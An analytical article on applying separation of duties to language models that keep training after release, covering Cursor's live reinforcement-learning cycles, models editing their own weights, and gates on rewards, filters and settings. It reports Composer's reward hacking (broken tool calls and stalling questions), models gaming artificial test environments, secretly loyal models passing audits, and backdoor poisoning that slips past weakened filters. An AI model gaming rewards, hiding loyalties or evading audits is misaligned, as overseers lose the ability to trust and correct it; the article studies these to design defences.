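# Separation of duties for language models that keep training after deployment

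## Separation of duties and the frozen model it relies on

Separation of duties is a long-standing rule in accounting and computer security that the person who makes a critical change cannot also approve it or put it into effect. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. In its payroll example, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare one. A clerk with both powers could invent an employee and collect the salary. If a supervisor has to authorise the list of payments before it goes to the bank, the clerk can succeed only with an accomplice or if the supervisor does not read the list.

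Companies that build large language models have the same reason to split the work, since a change to one widely used model alters the answers that millions of people get. So far, the end of training has been a convenient place to split it. One team trains the model, the model then stops changing, and other people test and release it. This arrangement is weakening because some developers now retrain a model every few hours on its users' reactions, some change a model without announcing it, and researchers are working on models that would keep learning while people use them.

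### The rule and the lock

Organisations enforce separation of duties in two ways, which NIST calls static and dynamic. Static enforcement means defining conflicting roles in advance, so that nobody who prepares paychecks can also hold the role that authorises them. Dynamic enforcement means checking when someone tries to act. NIST's example is the two-person rule, under which any authorised user can begin an operation and any other authorised user can complete it. AI companies use the term "two-party control" for a dynamic control, technical or procedural, that allows a sensitive action only when two people agree. It is less strict than static separation because two engineers on the same team can satisfy it, whereas static separation requires the approver to hold a different role.

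Neither stops people who conspire. NIST claims only that separation of duties helps to reduce malevolent activity "without collusion", in the control text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. NIST also wants staff who administer access kept apart from audit work, because an administrator who did both could grant himself access and then edit the log. It tells organisations to consider all their systems together, because privileges that look harmless in two separate systems may be dangerous when one person holds both. The version closest to AI comes from ordinary software. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, an entry in a catalogue of controls for software supply chains, describes barring contracted developers from moving code they wrote into production, the environment that serves real users.

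*Frontier Model Security*, published in July 2023 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls two-party control necessary for advanced AI. It recommends this control for every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. In the design it describes, nobody has standing access to the environments that production depends on. An employee who needs to get in asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives temporary access. Anthropic argues mostly from precedent. The most secure vaults need two people with two keys, and manufacturers, food producers, makers of medical devices and financial firms all have their own forms of multi-party review. Large technology companies already use the pattern to guard against insiders and the most advanced outside attackers, and Anthropic thinks that even young AI labs have the resources for it.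 These precedents are good evidence that the pattern suits vaults and software releases, but they don't establish how well it suits a model that changes several times a day.

Anthropic's published account of its own implementation is narrower than the recommendation. In May 2025, when it adopted a security standard called ASL-3, Anthropic described a system for controlling access to model weights, the numbers that make up a model. An employee authenticates with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires. The standard is meant to prevent theft. Anthropic also reported extra reviews for some edits to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, cryptographically signed submissions, and designated teams that own the critical parts. Claude helps review the routine edits.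 These measures bear on tampering, but the account gives far more detail about who can access the weights than about who can change them and deploy the result.

### What the freeze gives each team

Training adjusts a model's weights, which determine how the model behaves. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from January 2026, describes each weight as controlling how strongly one artificial neuron's activity influences another's. The weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, the long and expensive first stage, the developer has the model predict enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights in response to its errors. Post-training then adjusts the same weights towards the conduct the developer wants, often using people's ratings of the model's answers. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can later test, serve or restore.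 To release the model, the developer puts one checkpoint on the servers that answer users. Conventionally, the weights then stay fixed, so telling the model it did a good job does not change them.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the life cycle of a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the freeze is easy to miss. The freeze matters when an outside evaluator, such as a government safety institute, assesses a model. The institute receives the model from the developer, runs a set of tests, and writes a report on the model's capabilities and risks, after which the developer deploys the model or holds it back. The report is useful to the public only because users get the same model that the institute tested.

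Handovers inside a company rely on the same identity. The trainers pass on a file, the testers attach their results to it, and the release team can compute its digital fingerprint and refuse to load any other file. Each group decides about something the previous group can no longer alter, provided the company has removed the trainers' access to the servers. Similarly, the payroll supervisor's signature works as a check only if the clerk can't edit the list afterwards.

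*In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what a released checkpoint accumulates: a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make the model misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, an outside party's sign-off. All of these refer to one specific set of weights. The paper therefore treats the loss of this certification as the main drawback of letting a deployed model learn, ahead of the computing required.

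*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes the largely static state of current language models to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old abilities as it learns new ones. The fixed model that separation of duties relies on is therefore a by-product of an engineering problem, not a safeguard developers adopted against insiders, and it could disappear as engineers solve that problem.

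*Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning. It grants that a developer can exhaustively test a fixed system and catalogue its failures before release, but argues that as the world changes, the system will either degrade unsafely or need people to intervene, and both carry their own risks. This is a fair objection to leaving a model unchanged for years. It is a much weaker objection to separation of duties, because a developer can update a model often and still require someone other than the author of each change to approve it.

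### Three ways the weights change after release

A silent update, in which the developer changes a served model without telling users and customers, is the mildest departure from the frozen life cycle. The developer still makes changes in discrete steps and may well freeze and test each new version. Teams inside the company still work with a fixed model, so their duties can stay as separate as before. Outsiders, however, can no longer assume that the model is fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that today's model may or may not be identical to yesterday's, and that developers disclose little about how often they update. A hospital that tested a model in March cannot tell in May whether its results still apply. Silent updates also help an insider, because customers who never expect an announcement don't question an unannounced change.

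In online reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly retrains the deployed model on rewards computed from its recent interactions with real users, then serves the new checkpoint. The coding-tool company Cursor has run such a cycle in about five hours. Each checkpoint is still a file that a gate can hold back before it is served, but at Cursor's pace a human reviewer would face more than thirty a week. The weights now also depend on users' reactions and on the reward function, the code and settings that turn those reactions into scores. Restricting access to the weights would therefore not, by itself, stop an engineer from altering the next checkpoint by editing the reward function.

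Continual learning in the strict sense removes the release step, because the weights change while the model is in use. The Oxford paper gives the example of CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, its users are working with a model that nobody has tested. Transformer reported that the computer scientist Yejin Choi raised the same problem at Davos in January 2026, warning that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Separation of duties faces a more basic problem than outdated tests, because there is never a finished version for a second person to approve. That person can approve the learning method beforehand, or limit how far the weights may move, but cannot examine the resulting model before people use it.

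Opinions differ on how close this is. Researchers at Oxford wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still far off by the field's standards. Transformer quoted Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting a satisfactory solution that year, and the essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* also argues that weight-based learning may be closer than most people assume. By September, Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counted more than twenty startups built around some form of learning after deployment. The article predicted that routine weight updates would come later than the other forms, because businesses will first want answers about poisoned data, auditing and rollback (returning to an earlier checkpoint after a bad update).

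Partial forms of continual learning already exist in research. Google's Titans design, which Transformer describes, puts a small memory module beside a frozen core model, and the module updates its own weights in real time. The whole system should count as continual learning even though its core is frozen, because the combination of core and module soon differs from the one a reviewer approved. *In-Cell Learning* presents a method that aims to let a model update its own weights while the file the developer shipped stays the same. If that works in practice, a matching fingerprint on the file will no longer be enough to tell how the running model behaves.

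### Memory and retrieval leave the weights alone

Many products that seem to learn do not change their model's weights. When Claude recalls a user's earlier remark, it draws on chat information in a separate database, much as it would read an attached file. In retrieval, similarly, the software looks up documents and places their text in front of the model. These features are often called "continual learning" too, and *RADE* (2026), a proposal for organising deployed assistants, objects that the label covers demands on quite different timescales. An operator can correct or delete a memory item without retraining anything. *RADE* would make weight updates rarer and accompany them with regression tests, which check that old abilities and safeguards still work.

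A system can learn from its work while its model's weights stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) paired fixed-weight models with an external memory that turned each episode of work into short rules in plain language. As the memory filled, success rates rose for both Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download, and Claude Sonnet 5, while they stayed flat for versions without the memory. Each model also did better with the memory the other had built than with no memory. Whatever the systems had learned was therefore stored in text that a person could read, copy or erase.

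*Context Scaling* (2026) warns that even when the weights don't change, poisoned summaries and memories can spread errors from one session to the next, and repeated updates to stored material can shift what a model refuses to do. The paper recommends that developers keep versions of both memories and checkpoints, and make the rollback of each separately auditable. A company therefore needs controls over who can write to a shared memory, and these must be different from its controls over training because the remedies differ. An operator can delete a bad document, but nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a single bad behavior from the weights.

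### An insider with both powers

An insider is someone with legitimate access to the training or release systems who may misuse that access. If one engineer can both alter a model's goals and put the altered model into service, he needs no accomplice, and perhaps nobody else looks at what he did. The worst case is a secret loyalty, a disposition trained into a model to advance the interests of a particular person or group. Operators, auditors and users do not know the loyalty exists. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, names a hostile state and an executive at an AI company among the possible beneficiaries.

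The same paper reports that people can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available models and get them past black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only what goes into a model and what comes out. Even an honest tester with plenty of time to examine a frozen model might therefore approve a disloyal one, so a second reviewer at release is not enough, and someone also has to watch how the model is made. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* accordingly defines preserving a model's integrity as ensuring that no actor can make unauthorised or secret edits to the weights, the training data or the training infrastructure.

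Published commitments do not go that far yet. Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders but not "sophisticated" ones, a group that includes anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. It would be hard to train a model without such access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further and recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use the AI to cause catastrophe. The argument must address unauthorised modification of models and restraints on staff up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry and writes that it cannot commit to following it alone.

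As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of keeping central records of all critical AI development work by 1 January 2027 and having AI systems search them for signs that insiders, attackers or the models themselves have manipulated training. Such records could expose a culprit and might deter manipulation, but they do not hold a change back until someone else approves it. If a model retrains every few hours, an altered version could be in service before anyone reads the records.

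A developer that keeps training a model after release must therefore determine where in the update cycle, between collecting users' interactions and serving the next checkpoint, a gate can still stop a change. It must also decide who should approve changes at that gate, since one person may be in charge of the engineer who wrote the change, that engineer's teammate and the automatic test.

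## How a deployed model is retrained on its users

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models, and its staff have published two accounts of how they retrain those models on their users. One covers Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit as they type, and the other covers Composer, an agent that takes a request in plain language, reads the project's files, runs commands and changes the code. Cursor had an incentive to present its method favorably, but the accounts are detailed enough to trace most of the process by which a user's reaction affects the next checkpoint.

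### Rewarding Tab for accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab model runs on every user action and handles more than 400 million requests a day. When the model is confident enough, the editor shows its suggestion, and the user either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor tried to reduce unwanted suggestions by changing the model's weights so that it would not produce them in the first place. The alternative was to leave the model unchanged and filter its output, as GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, did in 2022. Copilot used a small statistical model to score each suggestion on eleven features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%.

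Cursor's engineers had to assign a reward to each outcome. In their simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. This is better than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50%, and the same training program would produce a model that shows far fewer suggestions. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other places in the code.

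The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users mainly gained fewer interruptions. Cursor took one and a half to two hours to release a checkpoint and gather users' reactions for another round of training.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

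In March 2026 Cursor described applying a similar method, which it calls real-time RL, to Composer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor reported live results for the preceding version, Composer 1.5. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5*, Cursor had already scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model and had spent more computing power on post-training than on pretraining.

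Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can imitate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but find it much harder to imitate the programmer. Training on live use removes that source of error and may also remove a second. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model sometimes detects that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks there to get a better reward. The same could happen in tests before release, since most of them are also artificial environments.

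Each pass through the cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, and code in the editor records how users respond to its work.
2. Data pipelines collect billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these interactions and turn the responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates from the rewards how to adjust all the model's weights, and applies the changes.
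4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and users' responses to it become the data for the next pass.

The whole pass takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues do not disclose who judges whether the results are good, how large a drop counts as significant, or how often a checkpoint fails. An engineer or a script might decide whether to deploy. They also do not say whether the people who write the reward function can change the tests, so an outsider cannot tell whether Cursor separates these duties.

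Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a model at the same time. The tests covered users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure for Composer 1.5 | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, though Cursor did not publish sample sizes, margins of error or the number of training cycles. Kept edits and dissatisfied replies are also the kind of response that a reward based on user behaviour would count. If Composer's reward counts them, training improved the measures it was optimising, which is weaker evidence that the code got better.

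### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, including reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the score without doing what the designers wanted. Cursor's staff describe two cases of reward hacking in Composer.

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, the structured command it uses to read a file or run a program. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model succeeds at a hard task one time in five, and that success scores 1 and failure scores −1. A real attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0 because Cursor discards the example. Since 0 is better than −0.6, training taught Composer to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

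The other case was harder to spot because the behaviour looked reasonable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and there was no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function.

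Jackson and colleagues do not say how they discovered the broken calls, and they do not report that the test suites caught either problem. If the monitoring covered the live product, as seems likely, checkpoints with the questioning habit had already passed the tests and reached users. Both problems came from honest mistakes, but an insider could write the same kind of rule on purpose.

Cursor argues that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. Cursor says each attempted hack therefore shows developers a problem to fix. The argument holds for failures that users notice and that the reward reflects. User complaints give little protection against a hidden change that leaves users satisfied, which is what a competent saboteur would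 aim for.

### The update in symbols

Tab learns by a policy-gradient method. The "policy" is the model, considered as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The method lets the model act, observes the rewards, and makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. In its simplest form, one update is:

θ′ = θ + η · mean[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

- θ stands for all the current weights and θ′ for the weights after the update.
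- s is the situation, such as the user's code and cursor position, and a is the action the model took, such as showing a particular suggestion.
- π(a | s; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in situation s.
- R(s, a) is the reward for that action.
- ∇ log π(a | s; θ), the gradient, has one number for each weight and gives the direction in which to nudge the weights to make a more likely.
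- η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

The mean runs over the recorded interactions. A positive reward pushes the weights towards repeating the recorded action, and a negative reward pushes them away from it. The policy gradient theorem guarantees that the mean points, on average, in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Jackson and colleagues stress in their account of Tab that this only works if the data is "on-policy", meaning that the model being trained chose the recorded actions itself.

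Suppose a model can fix a bug in two ways, and users' reactions are worth 0.6 on average for fix A and 0.5 for fix B, so training should favour A. If the current model picks each fix half the time, training on its own records pushes it towards A with a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and towards B with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so A gains. If the records instead come from an older checkpoint that picked A only a fifth of the time, the push is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 towards A and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 towards B. The update then moves the model towards the worse fix only because the older checkpoint tried it more often.

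Engineers can correct for this by multiplying each record by the current model's probability of the action divided by the older model's. Records of A then count 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and records of B 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, which restores 0.30 and 0.25. The correction adds noise, since one user's odd reaction to A also counts 2.5 times. Long answers make the noise much worse, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the current model were 1% more likely than the old one to choose each of a thousand tokens, that single answer would count about 21,000 times. Capping the multiplier reduces the noise but brings back some of the original error. The correction also can't supply users' reactions to behaviour that the older checkpoint never showed.

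Cursor reports that live training is noisy and needs large batches even with on-policy data. Its staff expect older data to make training harder and to raise the chance of over-optimising, which means pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured a related effect in a model that learned from rewards predicted by another model. The researchers checked the predictions against real results on 60 held-out starting points. With a fixed predictor, the agreement in sign between predicted and real results fell from 0.78 at training step 16 to 0.52 at step 64, which is about chance. The share of encouraged proposals that were worse than their group's average rose from 18% to 46%, and reached 55% by step 128. When the researchers kept refreshing the predictor, that share stayed between 30% and 36%. The experiment tested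 a stale predictor rather than a stale log of users' reactions, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't predict its size at Cursor.

Training on older data can still improve a model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on logs collected in advance, released it to simulated users, and trained it again on their feedback. With every method compared, the model improved in the first round, which used only the logs, and again in the second.

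### What a slow gate costs

While reviewers examine a new checkpoint, users keep using the old version, so the training team can't collect the data that only the new checkpoint can generate. The team can wait for the review to finish, which keeps the data fresh but allows fewer training cycles, or it can continue training on the old version's data, which guides the training less well.

At its fastest pace, Cursor can produce a checkpoint every five hours, or about 34 a week, so a two-day review spans 9.6 cycles. If the team waited for a two-day review of every checkpoint, each cycle would take 53 hours and Cursor would ship about three updates a week. At Tab's pace of one checkpoint every 1.5 to 2 hours, the same review would span 24 to 32 checkpoints.

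A one-hour gate would lengthen each pass from five hours to six and cut the number of updates by a sixth, to 28 a week. The technical objection to gates is therefore strong if every checkpoint needs days of human review, but weak if the gate is an automatic test or a quick second signature. The objection may weaken further as agents work on longer tasks. Composer now gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expects users to return every few hours or less often to judge a finished result. Feedback would then arrive more slowly with or without a gate, and an hour of review would add proportionally less delay.

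### Who else retrains on live users

When Cursor described Tab, it called its approach unusual. It wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data, and released a new model every few months. Developers can also use live user reactions to train these less frequent releases, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings in 2025. There is little public evidence about which developers frequently retrain models on users' reactions as of late 2026, and even the evidence about Cursor is limited.

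Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had finished acquiring it. Cursor now develops its most capable models with SpaceXAI, under the Grok name. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the model was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of users' past interactions with their code and tools. The reinforcement learning, however, took place in environments that teams of AI agents had built to the engineers' specifications. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Neither announcement mentions retraining on users' live reactions after release.

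Composer 2.5 remained available alongside Grok 4.5, and in August 2026 Cursor's Composer page still linked to the post on real-time RL. A link to an old announcement is weak evidence that the five-hour cycle is still running. Customers cannot tell from these pages how often Composer 2.5's weights change, if at all.

The other candidate is Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a blog post by the Tesla-focused shop BASENOR, reports that in March 2026 Musk confirmed weekly upgrades and asked users for feedback. The website aigazine describes a weekly cycle of deploying, collecting feedback, learning and validating, with A/B tests before each release. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither establishes whether xAI changes the weights every week or only the instructions and software around them. If the weights do change weekly, a two-day review would fit inside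 a single cycle, so xAI's updates would be far easier to review before release than Cursor's.

Two companies are too few to show how common this practice is. A developer can retrain on live reactions without announcing it. If a developer says only that user data helps improve a model, readers can't tell whether the improvement arrives in five hours or in the next major release.

In *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 20 specialised models in coding, cybersecurity, healthcare, finance and law, and found that developers rarely package their update methods as reusable workflows. They recommend an update cycle in which developers decide whether to release a model based on the risk of regressions, and log what changed, why, and who approved it. Much of the industry would have to build such a process before it could separate the duties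 within it.

### Models that edit their own weights

In Cursor's cycle, engineers design the training, and an optimiser (the program that applies the policy-gradient update) changes the weights. Researchers have begun to hand more of this work to the model. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) presents SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training examples and settings. Ordinary fine-tuning then applies them, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for those that improved its performance. The same model writes the changes and receives them, but the paper notes that developers could split the two roles.

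In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the optimiser. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python session where it could read and overwrite a copy of its weights. The model could run code up to 200 times, and could run itself 20 times to compare edited and unedited weights on the same problems. The software blocked gradient calculations, so every new value had to come from the model's own reasoning.

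In one session, 80.5% of the model's answers had hit the length limit, while 96% of those it finished were correct. From these figures, the model concluded that it reasoned well but failed to stop. It then compared its internal activity on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, found a direction in which the two sets differed, and weakened that direction by 5% in two matrices of one layer. Accuracy on new problems, with a longer limit, rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

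The researchers got larger gains when they added a check. The software tested the finished edit once on problems that the model could not see, and the model then submitted or withdrew the edit. In the first eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, and another raised it by 4.0 points. The best edit changed one kind of internal setting by the same amount in every layer that had it. After this change, fewer answers reached the length limit. Each session started from the original weights, so the experiment does not show whether a model can build on its own improvements, or how far it would drift if it did.

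Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model broke itself in every test it ran and withdrew its edits at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, although four sizes and a handful of sessions are weak evidence for a general rule.

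The researchers also had the 27-billion-parameter model repair a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise, which left the copy unable to solve anything. The model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped values in 19 healthy matrices. Accuracy recovered to 33.0%, against 58.5% for the undamaged original. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy recovered to 55.0%. The full repair had done well on the model's own tests despite the harmful changes because, as a whole, it was so much better than the broken copy.

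*A Bias in Disguise* (November 2026) puts these results in context. It studied a small model whose maths score suffered from the same kind of endless loop. OpenAI's Astra model had already improved the small model by editing its weights. Plain gradient descent, the standard training technique, raised the score from 15% to between 40% and 45% in minutes, using 50 of the small model's own answers. Astra's edit scored 5 to 6 points higher when answers could be very long, and much lower when they could not. The gradient edits stopped the loops without adding skill. They needed to change as few as 140 weights, so a gate that checked only the number of changed weights would have approved such an edit.

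*IWIBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing model weights without gradients, found that Astra was the best editor tested. All 273 of Astra's successful edits changed the same matrix, which the edited model uses both to read input tokens and to choose output tokens. The strongest editors stood out for repeatedly revising their changes and weighing the side effects.

The editing happens in separate sessions, each ending with a fixed model that somebody could test, so it is not yet continual learning in the strict sense. But in the work of Fan and colleagues, the same model wrote the edit, tested it and decided whether to submit it, and even the added check left that decision with the model. The researchers want every such model evaluated for safety and confirmed by a person before use. Their method also needs no training system. The sessions behind the largest gains each took a few hours on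 a single GPU and required only the ability to run the model and overwrite its weights. A company that guards its training cluster but lets the staff who run its servers write to the weights would therefore not prevent this kind of editing.

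## Controlling the data, rewards and code that steer each update

In a cycle like Cursor's, an engineer can alter the model without touching the weights by editing the training data, rewards, code or settings and waiting for the next checkpoint. These inputs can also change the model in ways no one intended, as happened with Composer's two reward hacks. One came from a filtering rule and the other from the reward function.

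### Five inputs and who edits them

Developers rarely publish who may edit what, so the second column of this table gives a typical division of work, not any one company's. A "separate owner" is someone outside the team that normally edits an input. No change to that input takes effect without the separate owner's involvement.

| Input | Usual editor | What an insider could do | What a gate would require |
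|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of interactions to keep | Product and data engineers | Drop conversations in which users objected to a favoured answer | Second reviewer; log of how many records each rule keeps |
| Filters | Data and safety engineers | Weaken a filter so that planted examples survive | Separate owner; planted test samples on every pass |
| Reward function | Post-training researchers | Add a signal, shift the weighting, or favour one person or company | Separate owner; logged change; old and new scores side by side |
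| Training code | Machine-learning engineers | Hide a special case that multiplies certain rewards | Review by someone other than the author; proof that the reviewed code is the code that runs |
| Settings | Whoever launches the run | Enlarge the steps or loosen the limit on how far the model moves | Agreed ranges; second signature for anything outside them |

The choice of which interactions to train on helps determine what counts as success. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions. Users put a heart on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and used them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how likely a reply is to get a heart. Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations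 and personal writing. By choosing this signal, Meta gave those conversations a large influence on how the chatbot talks to everyone.

Users seldom react to a refusal with a heart, even when the chatbot was right to refuse, so the reward model learned to give refusals lower scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the examples responsible, but this helped little, so they left the data mostly unfiltered and used a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. This choice is defensible, but it makes one input depend on another. Suppose one engineer removes a filter because the safety reward counteracts the bias, and a colleague later reduces the weight on safety. Each change could pass its own review, yet together they would leave the bias uncorrected. At least one approver therefore has to review all the inputs together, much as NIST advises for privileges spread over several systems.

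Filters are a good target for an insider because a small loss of accuracy lets through much more planted text. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, start from an experiment in which 250 planted documents, about 287,000 tokens, gave models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on. If a filter catches 99.9% of planted text, an attacker has to plant about 287 million tokens for enough to get through. If it catches 99%, the attacker needs only about 29 million. An insider who slightly weakens the filter can therefore cut the amount an outside accomplice has to plant by nine-tenths, while the filter still catches nearly everything. The totals are speculative, because they concern pretraining on public text and assume that 250 documents would also be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, but the tenfold difference depends only on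 the two catch rates.

Banerjee and Aarne would require more than one person to authorise any change to a dataset or filter. They would also divide the filters among several teams so that no ordinary insider understands the whole pipeline. They concede that this slows the work and concentrates knowledge in the few people who see all of it. They also suggest planting known bad samples that a working filter should catch. This check is more practical for a five-hour cycle because a program can run it on every pass.

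Training settings get less attention than data but can matter as much. Meta's training included a penalty that grew as the model's answers diverged from the starting model's. An insider who reduced such a penalty would let the same rewards move the model further, without changing the data or the reward function. Most settings are single numbers, so a program can reject any value outside an agreed range, and people need to review only the exceptions.

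### Why the inputs are the earliest place for a gate

Checking changes to the inputs can stop a bad one before it affects the weights. It is also a more manageable job for human reviewers. Someone reviewing the output of Cursor's five-hour cycle would face a stream of checkpoints whose weights nobody can read. The filters, reward function and settings can stay the same from one cycle to the next, and an edit to them may be only a few lines of text. No good public figures show how often developers change their reward functions, but they are unlikely to do it every five hours, because live rewards are noisy and a new one takes time to evaluate.

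User interactions change on every pass, and nobody can read billions of tokens before the next one. People can approve the rules for collecting and filtering these interactions, but automatic checks have to cover the records.

A slow review also does less harm here than at the checkpoint. If reviewers hold a new reward function for two days, training can continue on fresh data with the old one, and the company loses only two days of whatever improvement the new function would have brought. Urgent repairs are an exception, because once a model has found a loophole in its reward, every further training pass strengthens its habit of exploiting it. The company can then pause training until a second person has read the repair, which means missing a few updates.

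Input edits also deserve this attention because they persist. Later training may undo an insider's one-time change to the weights, but an altered reward function pushes the model in the same direction on every training pass until someone finds it.

The main objection to these controls is that they slow work down. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the controls they propose reduce productivity enough to put companies off. Researchers need to try out rewards and settings freely, and requiring a second person to approve every trial on a private copy of the model would achieve little. Approval should be required when a new input first affects a model that real users will get. This includes small tests on users, because those users are already receiving the changed model.

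### How one setting changes the goal

Suppose a developer gives each reply two scores between 0 and 1, one for user approval and one for conformity to the company's written rules. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w × approval + (1 − w) × conformity

Here w is an ordinary setting, separate from the model's weights. The model can answer a certain question with a reply that bends the rules or with one that follows them but pleases users less.

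| | Approval | Conformity | Reward at w = 0.3 | Reward at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55 | 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75 |
| Second reply | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.18 + 0.56 = 0.74 | 0.42 + 0.24 = 0.66 |

At w = 0.3, training favours the second reply by 0.19. If someone swaps the two weights, training favours the first reply by 0.09. From the next pass onwards, training then pushes the model towards pleasing users at the expense of the rules, even though the developer has launched nothing new and the training program is the same.

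For this pair, the preference reverses when w passes 4/7, or about 0.57. Other pairs reverse at other values, so even a small edit to w changes the preferred answer to some questions. An insider can also reverse the preference without changing w, which a gate that guarded only the weighting would miss. If he divides every conformity score by four before the program adds it in, the first reply earns 0.34 and the second 0.32, with w still at 0.3.

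Reviews would be more reliable if the reviewer ran the old and new reward functions on the same few thousand stored pairs of replies and listed the pairs that the two functions rank differently. The reviewer could then read those replies and judge whether the new preferences are what the company wants, without following the code. This check would still miss a rule that applies only to rare conversations, such as those that mention a particular politician, so someone other than the code's author also has to read the code.

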